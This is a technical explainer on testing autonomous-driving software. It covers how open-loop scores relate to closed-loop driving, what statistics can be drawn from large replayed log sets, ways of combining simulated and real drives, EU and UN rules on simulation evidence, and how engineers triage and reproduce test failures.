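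DiffusionDriveV2 adds reinforcement learning to the earlier DiffusionDrive. The extra training raised the open-loop score on NAVSIM but made closed-loop driving worse. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both policies in closed loop for 8 seconds on hard NAVSIM scenes. DiffusionDrive scored 43 out of 100 and DiffusionDriveV2 scored 30. With reactive traffic, the scores were 45 and 32.

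### How long the car drives

Zhao and colleagues built the BridgeSim simulator to run policies from different benchmarks under the same conditions. They rebuilt 421 NAVSIM scenes in MetaDrive, an existing driving simulator, and rendered new camera images there. Both the open-loop and closed-loop scores come from these scenes, so the images look alike in both modes, unlike in the comparison of NAVSIM with Bench2Drive.

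Five policies each received an open-loop score for their 4-second plans and then drove in closed loop for 4, 8, 12 and 16 seconds. The open-loop scores predicted performance on the 4-second drives reasonably well, but the correlation fell quickly as the drives became longer than the plans. The theory of compounding errors would suggest this.

The direction of the result is more believable than its size, because with five policies even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.99.

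Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that part of the cause is how policies choose between plans. Many policies generate several candidate plans and use a learned scorer to choose one. Zhao and colleagues instead chose the candidate that scored best when checked against the true positions of the road and the other cars. The closed-loop results improved, and the improvement grew once the drives lasted longer than 4 seconds. The policies had often generated a better plan than the one they chose. But part of the improvement comes from giving the selector exact information that a camera-based policy doesn't have.

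Zhao and colleagues also tested the effect of the images separately by keeping the car on its recorded path and changing only how the scene looked. The planning error rose sharply, but a learned correction to the policies' internal representation of the scene removed most of the increase. They conclude that unfamiliar images are largely a fixable problem and that the main gap comes from training policies on whole fixed plans, even though a driving car carries out only the start of each plan.

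### Whether gains from more training carry over

Developers also use open-loop scores to decide whether to train a larger model on more data. In BridgeSim, Zhao and colleagues write that open-loop gains from more data do not transfer reliably to closed-loop driving. They base this claim on two earlier studies and did not train any policy on different amounts of data themselves. Their scaling experiment varied the number of candidate plans a policy generates while driving. More candidates helped little when the policy's own scorer selected the plan, but helped consistently with the improved selection method.

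Waymo tested scaling directly and found that the open-loop gains carried over to closed-loop driving. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) covers 84 models of one design, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, which Waymo trained to predict the movements of everyone in a scene. Prediction loss and displacement errors both fell as the computing power used for training increased by a factor of more than 100.

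The researchers then briefly retrained models from this series to plan for the ego vehicle alone, given a route, and ran them in 30-second closed-loop simulations. The simulator combined replayed traffic with road users controlled by a learned model. Ten times a second, the policy sampled 128 possible plans, chose one close to the average of the rest, and followed it for a tenth of a second. The researchers also adjusted the models to be about equally assertive, so that differences in assertiveness would not be mistaken for differences in model quality.

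The number of failed scenarios $\eta$ fell with training compute $C$ along the curve

$$\eta(C) = a\,C^{b} + K_\eta$$

where $b$ is negative and $K_\eta$ is a number of failures that more compute doesn't remove. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the failures above $K_\eta$ by the same proportion. The researchers conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. They attribute the opposite findings elsewhere to comparisons between models that differed in architecture, size and training objective all at once.

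The result is good evidence for one design, with two qualifications. First, a scenario counted as a failure if the policy collided or if it progressed much more or much less than the human driver had. The closed-loop measure therefore partly rewards imitating the human, as the training loss does, which makes it easier for the two to agree. Second, the models worked from object positions and maps, so the study did not test whether gains carry over when the simulator has to render images.

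*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied only the amount of training data. It trained models by imitation on increasing numbers of scenes, three times at each size from different random starting points, and tested their driving in unseen scenarios in GPUDrive, another simulator. Collisions and departures from the road became rarer with more data, but the gains levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. More data does improve closed-loop driving up to that point, but Zhao and colleagues may be right about a developer who already has far more.

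Waymo's finding and iPad's seem to conflict, because both concern a single family of models, yet the iPad versions with better collision scores drove worse. The likely reason is that Waymo's models differ much more from one another. They range from small and weak to large and strong, so almost any sensible score would put them in roughly the right order, whereas the 20 versions of iPad were nearly equal. A routine software update is usually more like the step from one iPad version to the next than like a hundredfold increase in compute, so open-loop scores are least reliable when a developer wants to know whether this week's version drives better than last week's.

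## How much confidence a very large log set gives

A developer with a large archive can replay millions of logged miles on every new software version and detect even small differences between versions. More logs improve the statistical precision of a result, meaning how close a measured rate is to the one that an endless supply of similar logs would give. The result's validity, meaning whether the software would behave the same way on the road, depends instead on the simulator, the simulated traffic and the choice of logs.

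Replaying more miles narrows the confidence interval for an event rate but does not correct errors caused by the simulator. Suppose the software brakes for no reason 10 times per million miles on the road, but a simulator fault hides a fifth of these events, so the rate in replay is 8. A million replayed miles would contain about 8 events, giving a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 13.5 per million, which includes the true rate. A hundred million miles would contain about 800 events, giving an interval of 7.4 to 8.6, which excludes it.

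### What a run without events proves

Precision is easiest to calculate for a test in which nothing goes wrong. Suppose every mile has the same small probability $p$ of a false braking event, independently of the others. The probability of $N$ miles without one is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; N\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

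The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$ when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

Ten million replayed miles without a false braking event therefore give an upper bound of 0.3 events per million miles, or one every 3.3 million miles. That is a low rate for one driver but not for a large fleet. Waymo says its cars drive millions of miles per week, so a fleet of that size could have a false braking event about once a week without contradicting the test result. A single event in the ten million miles would raise the bound from $3/N$ to about $4.7/N$.

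Deaths are so rare that the same calculation gives a much larger mileage. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would need to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the same rate, because the relative uncertainty of a count is inversely proportional to its square root.

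Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's figure. Waymo still does not report deaths as a separate category because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. It does have enough miles to compare crashes with a serious injury or worse. Its figures imply about 3 of these, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance. The 95% interval around a count of 3 is about 0.6 to 8.8, so chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

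Replay can cover 275 million miles much faster than a fleet can, but it would not give the same evidence as driving those miles on the road. An open-loop run can't contain a death that didn't happen in the recorded drive, and whether anyone dies in a closed-loop run depends on how the simulator models the other drivers.

The rule of three also assumes that the rate is constant and the miles are independent. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break these assumptions, although the models may still be useful approximations. Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software releases, which the company pools because each has too few miles on its own. Replay avoids this pooling, since one version can drive the whole archive, but the archive may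 be much less varied than its mileage suggests.

### When ten million miles count as fewer

Many logged miles are nearly identical because a robotaxi fleet covers the same streets every day. If a bridge's shadow doesn't make the software brake on Monday, it probably won't on Tuesday. A hundred passes under that bridge give more confidence than one, because the light and traffic change, but much less than passes under a hundred different bridges.

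Survey statisticians have a formula for this. If the set consists of groups of $m$ similar segments, and $r$ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

If ten million one-mile segments include 100 from each stretch of road, with a correlation of $r = 0.1$, the denominator is 10.9 and the set is equivalent to about 920,000 independent miles. A run with no false braking then shows only that false braking happens less than once every 300,000 miles or so. The formula is approximate for rare events, and $r$ is hard to estimate when there are no events to correlate. Engineers could estimate it from more common events, such as braking requests too weak to count as false activations.

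The correction matters most if the software will later drive on other roads. If the service will stay on the streets where the logs were recorded, the logs already cover most of the places where it could fail, and the remaining question is how well they cover the weather, light and traffic. Replaying a log a second time with the same software adds no information if the simulator gives identical results each time.

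Recordings from older hardware should be counted separately. If six of the ten million miles come from cars with an earlier camera, only four million miles are evidence for the current one, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 to 0.75 false-braking events per million miles. Including the other six million assumes that the change of camera does not affect false braking. An engineer can test that assumption on stretches of road that both cameras recorded.

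Logs of older software are less of a problem for testing a detector than for testing a planner, because the planner starts from the speeds and positions that the older version chose. If the older version approached roundabouts slowly, even a million miles of its logs contain hardly any fast approaches. A new version that tends to approach fast will be tested on fast approaches mostly after the simulated car has diverged from the recorded drive.

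### Correcting a set chosen for difficulty

Developers often fill their test sets with hard cases because ordinary miles reveal few faults, so the failure rate on such a set is not the failure rate on the road. Estimating the road rate also requires knowing how often each kind of situation occurs in real use, which Zhao and colleagues call the "operational profile", a term from software engineering. Without it, a developer could test every category of scenario on a list and still have no estimate of the risk per mile.

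The profile also matters for deciding which faults to fix. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of normal operation. Testing on a set of rare situations may reveal many such faults, but fixing them all could improve safety less than fixing one that causes a failure every few years.

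If engineers know the profile, they can correct the estimate by dividing the driving into strata, measuring the rate in each, and weighting each rate by the stratum's share of real miles. With $W_h$ as that share, $k_h$ as the number of events and $N_h$ as the replayed miles in stratum $h$, the corrected rate and its variance are approximately

$$\hat\lambda = \sum_h W_h\,\frac{k_h}{N_h} \qquad\qquad \text{Var}(\hat\lambda) \approx \sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{k_h}{N_h^2}$$

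Here is an invented test of a million miles, half of them in work zones.

| Kind of driving | Share of real miles | Miles replayed | False braking events | Events per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 95% | 200,000 | 2 | 10 |
| Busy junctions | 4.5% | 300,000 | 15 | 50 |
| Work zones | 0.5% | 500,000 | 100 | 200 |

The test had 117 events in a million miles. The weighted rate is 0.95 × 10 + 0.045 × 50 + 0.005 × 200, or about 12.8 events per million miles, so the raw rate is about nine times too high.

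The weighted rate has a standard error of 6.7, more than half the estimate, and nearly all of that error comes from the two events on ordinary roads. The work-zone miles are useful for finding faults but contribute almost nothing to the estimate of the overall rate. If the team had replaced 450,000 of them with ordinary miles, the standard error would have been about 3.8. Adding hard cases would improve the estimate if nearly all failures happened in them, as may be true of serious collisions.

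Driving 200,000 miles on ordinary roads without an event would not solve the problem either. By the rule of three, the event rate there could still be as high as 15 per million miles. Ordinary roads make up 95% of the driving, so they could add as much as 14 events per million miles to the overall rate, more than the whole estimate in the example.

Waymo weights human crash rates the same way, to compare its cars with people driving in the same places. The human rate of crashes with a serious injury or worse is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo weights the rates in its five areas by its mileage in each, which gives an overall human rate of 0.21. It makes a similar adjustment within each city because some districts are more dangerous than others.

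Weighting is only as accurate as the data used to set the weights. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day, because the figures on how far people drive are annual averages. Weighting also can't make up for situations missing from the set, such as driving in snow, which its cities almost never get.

### Checking the simulator against the road

A large log set makes Applied Intuition's check on undisturbed segments, where the same software should reproduce the recorded drive, much more sensitive. With thousands of segments, the check can measure small systematic errors in the simulator as well as the gross errors that a single segment can reveal.

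Suppose an engineer picks 1,000 undisturbed segments at random, runs each from its first frame, and records the pose divergence after 5 seconds. The simulated car is on average 0.4 m behind the recorded one, with a standard deviation of 1 m between segments. The standard error of that average is 1/√1,000, or about 3 cm, so the lag is real, and perhaps the simulated brakes are too strong. With only 20 segments, the standard error would be 22 cm and the lag could be chance. A large log set makes an error in the simulator much easier to find, though it doesn't remove the error.

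The average has to use signed distances. If half the cars finished 1 m ahead and half 1 m behind, the unsigned average would be 1 m but the signed average would be zero, which would suggest random differences in timing rather than a wrong vehicle model. Running every segment twice would help to tell these causes apart, because the gap between identical runs shows how much of the divergence is noise.

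Adding more segments doesn't change which kinds of situations the check covers. Excluding takeovers leaves out the situations the software handled worst, which are the ones developers most want to simulate. A new version of the software also has no undisturbed segments of its own until it has driven on the road.

*Simulations For Evaluating Driving Behaviors Of Autonomous Vehicles* (Pedersen, 2022), a Waymo patent application, describes a system that runs several simulations of a manoeuvre such as pulling over to the kerb, including a replay of a logged run, and compares them to verify that the simulated behaviour is realistic. Developers could then use the simulator for new situations, including cities where the fleet has not driven. These uses need more evidence than the comparison provides. A simulator that reproduces kerbside stops in Phoenix may still be wrong about steep streets, because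 the Phoenix logs did not test how it models slopes.

A better test would be for engineers to simulate a new version on old logs, record the predicted rate of hard braking in each stratum before the version is driven, and compare it with the actual rate once the version has driven with safety drivers on board. Zhao and colleagues propose a related measure, Risk Estimation Fidelity, of how well risk estimates from synthetic tests agree with those from real ones.

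### Combining real and simulated drives

Luo and colleagues combine a few real drives with many simulated ones in *Sim2Val*. They use control variates, an established statistical technique that uses an easily collected measurement to estimate the average of a harder-to-collect one more precisely.

Suppose 100 real drives through junctions have an average gap to the nearest vehicle of 10.0 m. Simulations of the same 100 drives give an average of 11.0 m, and simulations of 5,000 other logged drives give 10.6 m. The simulated gap is larger for the 100 drives than for the others, so their junctions were evidently slightly roomier than usual, and the real average of 10.0 m is probably a little too high. The corrected estimate is 10.0 m minus some fraction of the 0.4 m difference between the simulated averages.

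In general, $F_i$ is the real result of drive $i$, $G_i$ is the simulated result of the same drive, and $G'_j$ is the result of one of the $N$ drives that exist only in simulation. With $n$ pairs, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(F_i - \beta G_i\big) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\beta G'_j$$

where $\beta$ determines how much the simulations count. The simulator's constant errors cancel. If it adds 1 m to every gap, the first sum loses $\beta$ metres and the second gains $\beta$ metres. The simulated figures therefore don't need to be right on average. They need only be larger in the scenes where the real figures are larger.

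The best $\beta$ follows from the variance. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the real results, $s^2$ that of the simulated ones and $C$ the covariance between them,

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\big(\sigma^2 - 2\beta C + \beta^2 s^2\big) + \frac{\beta^2 s^2}{N}$$

This is smallest when $\beta = \frac{N}{n+N}\cdot\frac{C}{s^2}$. Putting that back, and writing $\rho$ for the correlation $C/(\sigma s)$, gives

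$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 - \rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right)$$

Without simulations the variance would be $\sigma^2/n$, so the term in brackets is the share of that variance that remains. With a correlation of 0.9 and many more simulated drives than real ones, that share is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so simulation cuts the variance by 81%. Without simulation, a developer would need more than five times as many real drives to get the same precision. The table shows the cut for other cases.

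| Correlation | As many extra simulated drives as real ones | Five times as many | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 21% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 24.5% | 41% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 40.5% | 67.5% | 81% |
| 0.99 | 49% | 82% | 98% |

NVIDIA's *Which open-source simulation frameworks are purpose-built for testing self-driving car policies* (2026) advertises a reduction of this kind, "up to 83 percent", for its simulator AlpaSim. It doesn't name a study, but the figure matches the best result in *Sim2Val*, 82.9%.

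That result comes from the paired junction and bend drives described earlier. Luo and colleagues added 781 simulated-only events to the 138 real ones at junctions, and 423 to the 75 on bends. The variance of the average distance to the nearest vehicle fell by 82.9% at junctions and 69.5% on bends. The variance of the distance from the lane centre fell by 81.7% at junctions. The paper reports a fall of 74.3% on bends, but the variances printed beside that figure imply a fall of more than 90%, so either the percentage or the variances must be wrong.

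For the nearest vehicle at junctions, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995. Combining 138 real events with 781 that were only simulated cut the variance by 83%, and real drives alone would have needed 807 events to reach the same precision. Even a perfect simulator could have cut the variance by only 85%, because the simulated-only events made up 85% of all 919. Running more simulations would have cut it further, but a better simulator would have made almost no difference.

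Luo and colleagues also used open-loop results in nuPlan to make estimates of closed-loop results more precise, since closed-loop runs take more computation. In scenes near long vehicles, where the correlation for displacement error was 0.79, 350 closed-loop runs combined with open-loop data gave the same precision as 715 without it. This is consistent with the finding that open-loop scores rank planners badly, because the correlation here is across scenes, and a score can show which scenes are difficult without showing which planner is better. A negative correlation of the same size would help just as much, since $\beta$ can be negative.

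When the raw correlation is weak, a small neural network can first learn to predict the result that is harder to obtain from the easier ones and from features of the scene. At intersections, open-loop data cut the variance by up to 22% when used directly and up to 35% with the network. However, pairs used to train the network can't also count towards the estimate. Luo and colleagues trained on other kinds of scene to keep more pairs for the estimate. In a test on a four-legged robot, simulated and real errors had a correlation of only 0.07, and the simulations neither improved nor worsened the estimate. The network raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the variance fell by only about 6%.

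Control variates still can't replace the 275 million miles. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a collision, every $F_i$ for collisions is zero, so the covariance with the simulated results is also zero and the formula gives the simulations no weight. The rule of three then applies to the 138 real drives alone and gives an upper bound of about 2% on the collision rate.

Luo and colleagues also assume that the real and simulated-only scenes are random samples of the same driving. If the 5,000 extra simulations in the junction example came from an archive of hard cases, they would break this assumption and shift the estimate towards difficult junctions. Weighting by stratum could partly correct this. The real drives also have to come from the version under test, so each new version needs some road miles before the method can be used on it. Logs of an earlier version can replace the simulator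 if the two versions perform poorly in the same scenes.

### What regulators ask of simulated evidence

EU law lets manufacturers use simulation as evidence for the approval of a fully automated vehicle, but requires them to show that the simulation is credible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) lists five properties to assess: what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which it will drive.

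Under the regulation, the manufacturer chooses the measures for comparing simulation with reality, sets the threshold, and justifies why the remaining gap is acceptable for the purpose of the test. The regulation sets no minimum correlation for all simulators. The measures may include detection rates, positions and speeds over time, or when the car starts to brake. Li and colleagues' trusted radius for rendered images would fit this scheme, but a manufacturer would have to explain why 90% of the detection score on the recorded path is enough.

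The validation scenarios must be sufficient for the simulator to perform "in the same manner" in other scenarios, which a check on undisturbed segments alone could hardly show. The manufacturer must also find out which parameters affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and calculate the combined uncertainty in the output. If the combined uncertainty is large, the manufacturer has to add safety margins. For example, a car that passes a pedestrian at 1.2 m in simulation, with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, would not meet a limit of 1 m.

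Random simulations must also be exactly repeatable, and the manufacturer must store every version of the simulator that produced evidence for approval, trace each result to its set-up, and describe everything in a "simulation handbook". The approval authority checks the documents and may carry out its own physical tests. After approval, the manufacturer must report every year on the vehicles' safety on the road and show that it is consistent with the assessment made before the launch. Replay on old logs can't provide this kind of comparison between prediction and outcome.

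The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Kalra and Paddock's arithmetic implies that, for deaths, it is almost impossible to prove statistically before launch that an automated vehicle's risk is no higher. This helps to explain why the regulation has such extensive requirements for the simulator and for monitoring after launch. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026, and ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* describes new technical requirements and validation procedures for cars that park themselves.

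Worldwide rules for fully automated driving are close but not yet in force. The UN's forum for vehicle standards approved its first such regulations in June 2026, including a shared method for validating vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, UN Regulation No. 185, on 30 July. It will be adopted and take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement object within six months, so the earliest date is the end of January 2027.

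The UN text relies less on fixed tests than a traditional vehicle standard does. According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that it depends more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service than on pass/fail criteria. A parallel global technical regulation, GTR No. 26, requires validation by simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A proposed amendment from June 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. On 15 October 2026, officials and industry held a first workshop on applying both texts, and they can still recommend changes.

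## Making sense of results from very large log sets

Replaying a very large log set gives a precise failure rate, but it also flags more failures than engineers can examine, many of them false. Triage, the sorting of flagged results into real software faults, simulation errors and harmless differences, can take more effort on large sets than running the tests.

### Ten real faults among ten thousand alarms

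Suppose a new software version has a real fault in 10 of one million segments, and the test flags all ten. The test also flags 1% of the other 999,990 segments, which adds about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alarm, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 21 weeks to review them all.

In general, if $f$ is the share of segments with a real fault, $d$ the share of those that the test catches, and $\alpha$ the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

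$$\frac{f\,d}{f\,d + (1-f)\,\alpha}$$

The share of alarms that are real doesn't depend on the number of segments, so a set of a thousand segments has the same problem, but it would produce only about ten alarms, which an engineer could review in an hour. The share also falls as the software improves, because its faults become rarer while the simulator's errors stay the same. With one real fault per million segments instead of ten, only about one alarm in 10,000 is real. Even with ten faults per million, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 1% to 0.001% for half the alarms to be real.

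A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Another test with a 1% false alarm rate would leave about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms, so one alarm in 11 would be real. But two simulations of the same log often share their mistakes. If the log places a parked car 40 cm too far into the lane, the ego vehicle may hit it in both simulations.

Large log sets make trivial differences statistically significant. If the difference in planned position between two software versions has a standard deviation of 1 m across segments, its average over a million independent segments has a standard error of 1 mm. An average difference of 3 mm would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but it would have no practical effect on the passengers.

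### Tracing a result to its cause

In open-loop replay, a difference between two software versions is easy to trace to a frame and a module. Deng, Zheng and colleagues describe the usual method in *Scenario-based Test Reduction and Prioritization for Multi-Module Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022). The new module runs on the recorded input, and a program compares its output with the recorded output frame by frame. For example, the old traffic-light detector may have output red where the new one outputs green on the same image. But this doesn't show which version was right or whether the difference mattered, since the car may have been turning into a street where that light didn't apply.

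A closed-loop collision matters more directly than an open-loop error, but its cause is harder to find. The ego vehicle may crash at second 9 because of a small steering error at second 3, and the planner, the traffic model and the rendered images all affect what happens in between. An engineer can separate these causes by changing one part of the simulation at a time. If the collision disappears when the planner receives exact object positions instead of rendered images, the likely cause is perception or rendering. If it disappears with a different traffic model, the likely cause is the other driver's behaviour. If it still happens after each change, the planner is probably at fault, although the vehicle model or the log could also be wrong.

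Replayed traffic makes results much harder to interpret, since most of the collisions it produced in AETHER were not the tested car's fault. Nygaard and colleagues also write in their patent that a replay with several road users may be realistic only until the software first departs from the recorded behaviour.

### Comparing two versions on the same segments

Running the old and new versions on the same segments removes much of this work, because an error in a log or simulator often affects both versions equally. Suppose the old version fails 1,000 of 100,000 segments and the new version fails 960. If they had run on different segments, the difference of 40 would have a standard error of about 44 and could easily be due to chance.

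On the same segments, the engineer can ignore every segment where the outcome did not change. Suppose 920 segments failed with both versions, 80 failed only with the old one, and 40 failed only with the new one. If the change made no overall difference, the 120 changed outcomes should divide about equally between improvements and regressions. McNemar's test, the standard statistical test for paired results like these, compares the two counts:

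$$z = \frac{80 - 40}{\sqrt{80 + 40}} \approx 3.7$$

A value this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. The engineer also has 40 new failures to review instead of 960. The calculation assumes that the segments are independent. If 30 of the 80 improvements come from one junction that the fleet crosses every day, the evidence is weaker than it looks.

The 920 shared failures still need review eventually, since they may include faults that both versions have, but a reviewer needs to classify each one only once. If a segment fails because of a known labelling error, engineers can correct the label or exclude the segment before testing the next version.

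### Rules and near misses

Engineers write rules that automatically flag certain runs, such as any in which the ego brakes harder than 4 m/s² with nothing ahead of it. Nygaard and colleagues list several events to flag: collisions, braking by a set amount within a set time, swerving within a lane, and partly leaving a lane and coming back. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses some real faults, so the team has to choose the threshold using segments that people have already classified.

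Collisions are too rare to compare most software versions, so near misses can be more informative. They can be measured by the time to collision or by the distance to the nearest object, which Waymo counts as negative when two objects overlap. Suppose the old version has 4 collisions in 100,000 segments and the new one has 7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the ego came within 50 cm of another road user in 400 segments with the old version and 520 with the new one, the difference of 120 is about four standard errors, even without pairing the segments. This increase could mean that the new version is more dangerous, or that it passes parked cars a little closer while remaining in full control.

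Detecting near misses and collisions depends on accurate object positions. Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that labelling errors in the logs create false collisions that count in the Sim Agents score. Running the detection rules on the recorded drive is an easy way to check for such errors. If the rules flag a collision on a drive that had none, the bounding boxes are wrong.

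Waymo's patents and patent applications describe more elaborate ways of sorting results. They show in detail how its engineers have thought about the problem, though they don't prove that the company uses these methods. *Using divergence to conduct log-based simulations* (Nygaard, Xu and Stout, 2021) describes a system that starts a timer when the simulated car departs from the recorded one, and flags a collision only if it happens before the timer expires. In the earlier braking example, the replayed follower hits the ego at about 4.3 seconds, so a 4-second timer would remove that false alarm. It would also miss a real fault that takes 5 seconds to develop, such as a slow drift out of the lane.

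Their patent also describes a second simulation, in which the simulated car follows the log until the point of divergence, and the software then takes control. This is useful if the event of interest comes late in a recording, because an unimportant early difference in speed could otherwise keep the car from reaching the situation the engineers wanted to test.

Pedersen scores the quality of a manoeuvre rather than only passing or failing it. For a car that pulls over to pick up a passenger, the measures include how far it overlaps a driveway or no-parking zone, its distance and angle to the kerb, how much it delayed other road users, and how much was lost by not using a better stopping place nearby. The system combines these into a weighted overall score, but also simulates the choice of stopping place, the decision process along the route and the manoeuvre itself separately. If the software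 chose a good place but stopped a metre from the kerb, for instance, the engineers know to look at the manoeuvre.

Two other Waymo documents compare a simulation with a reference drive. In *Using simulations to identify differences between behaviors of manually-driven and autonomous vehicles*, Cohen, Dupre and colleagues (2023) measure how far the simulated software gets ahead of or behind a human driver. This can expose overcautious driving, which collision rules never flag. *Simulations of Sensor Behavior in an Autonomous Vehicle* describes running the same software on recorded and on simulated sensor data from the same drive and comparing the objects it detects.

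### Running fewer segments

Most logs are repetitive, so developers can skip parts of them. Deng and colleagues built STRaP, a tool that describes each frame by features such as pedestrians, traffic lights and the other vehicles' actions. It divides a recording wherever these features change, shortens long stretches without changes, and deletes segments with the same features as another. Ten minutes in the same lane on a motorway might shrink to a few seconds. It then puts segments with rare features and broad coverage first.

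STRaP was tested on the open-source driving system Apollo, using simulator recordings from three road maps and faults inserted in Apollo's modules. It cut the recordings by more than 34%, and the shortened recordings still exposed 99% of the inserted faults that the full ones had. Its ordering scored 22% better than a random one on a standard measure of how early faults appear.

Inserted faults may be easier to find than real ones. STRaP can also preserve only the variety that its features describe. If shadows aren't among the features, two stretches of empty road look identical even if one passes under a bridge whose shadow triggers the brakes. Thousands of alarms would remain after a reduction of a third, so triage would still be a problem. And because STRaP removes ordinary driving more than rare situations, failure rates on the reduced set need reweighting before they can be used to estimate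 failure rates on the road.

Birchler et al. (2023) use machine learning to predict which tests are unlikely to reveal a fault, so that developers can skip them. Their tests are computer-generated, and it is an open question whether the approach works as well on recorded drives.

Another way to save machine time is to screen the whole set in open loop and run only the flagged segments in closed loop. If a closed-loop run with rendered images takes 90 seconds, a million segments need 25,000 hours on one machine. Running only the 5% of segments where the new version's plans differ most cuts this to 1,250 hours, plus the much shorter time for the open-loop runs. One version of the procedure in Nygaard and colleagues' collision patent also reduces the number of closed-loop runs by simultaneously replacing every road user the ego hit or nearly hit, instead of replacing one per run.

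Open-loop screening can miss faults that develop only while the software is driving. In LaWanle's tests at junctions, the policy garage usually planned close to the human's path from recorded positions, yet it failed nearly half of the turns when it drove. Engineers should therefore also run a random sample of the unflagged segments in closed loop. The sample has to be large. Even if 3,000 of the 950,000 unflagged segments run without a fault, the rule of three gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of 0.1% of segments with a fault, or 950 segments.

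### Runs that do not repeat

The same software can pass a test once and fail it the next time, so a different outcome between two versions may not come from the change in software. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 6,158 computer-generated scenarios on Apollo, 658 of which ended in a collision, and then repeated each scenario nine times. Each repetition reproduced between 86% and 91% of the collisions, and only 471 of the 658 (72%) happened every time.

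Apollo's planner always gives the same output for the same input. Results varied between runs because the planner uses the latest message it has received from each of the other modules, and small delays change which message that is. In one scenario, the car sometimes turned left from a lane meant for going straight and cut off a waiting vehicle, but it avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs.

A developer who ran that scenario once after a software change would have an 80% chance of seeing no collision even if the change had fixed nothing. The developer would need 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

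Random outcomes also obscure comparisons on large sets. If timing adds 500 changed outcomes in each direction to the example of 100,000 segments, the new version still has 40 fewer failures, but the standard error rises from 11 to about 33, so the improvement could be chance. The engineer also has 540 new failures to review instead of 40. This amount of noise is realistic, since identical runs of UniAD in AETHER had different collision outcomes about 5% of the time. Engineers can measure the noise by running the old version twice before they compare it with the new one.

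DeFT, a tool by Huai and colleagues, turns a closed-loop failure into an open-loop test. It records the messages that the modules exchange during a run, works out which ones the planner used for each plan, and feeds those messages to the planner again without running the rest of the system. This reproduced the faulty plan in every repetition for all 658 collisions, and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%, depending on how the scenarios were generated.

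The extracted test passes once the planner no longer produces the faulty plan. This doesn't prove that the new plan is safe, so a closed-loop run has to follow. The method also works only if the planner caused the collision, and Huai and colleagues did not test it on recorded drives.

Software that falls behind on a slow computer causes similar variation, and Applied Intuition warns that the problem is worst on cloud machines. At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.2 seconds means the car travels another 4 m before it starts to brake. A new version that needs more computing power may then seem to drive worse. Making the simulator wait for the software removes the problem from the results, but it also hides that a version is too slow for the car, which only a timing test on the car's own hardware can reveal.

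### Gaps in the logs

Some replay failures are caused by problems in the recorded log. *How Quality Metrics Reduced AEB Resimulation Failures from 73% to 3%* (Helmich, Rand and Tamke, 2026) describes a batch of open-loop tests of automatic emergency braking in which the simulation crashed in most runs. The failure rate fell because the new process stopped sending unusable recordings to the simulator. Checking which parts of each log were usable also produced 87 times as much valid test data from the same drives. The figures in the title come from a single batch and were reported by employees of Applied Intuition, which sells the software they used to fix the problem.

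The company found three kinds of bad data. Some logs were missing signals from the car's internal network, including its speed, for many minutes while the cameras kept recording. Others lacked a whole category of data, such as lane lines. The least obvious kind was empty segments, which occur when sensors start after the recorder or when the driver takes a break. The usual quality check measures the longest gap between two messages. A segment without any messages has no gaps, so the check returns zero and the segment passes.

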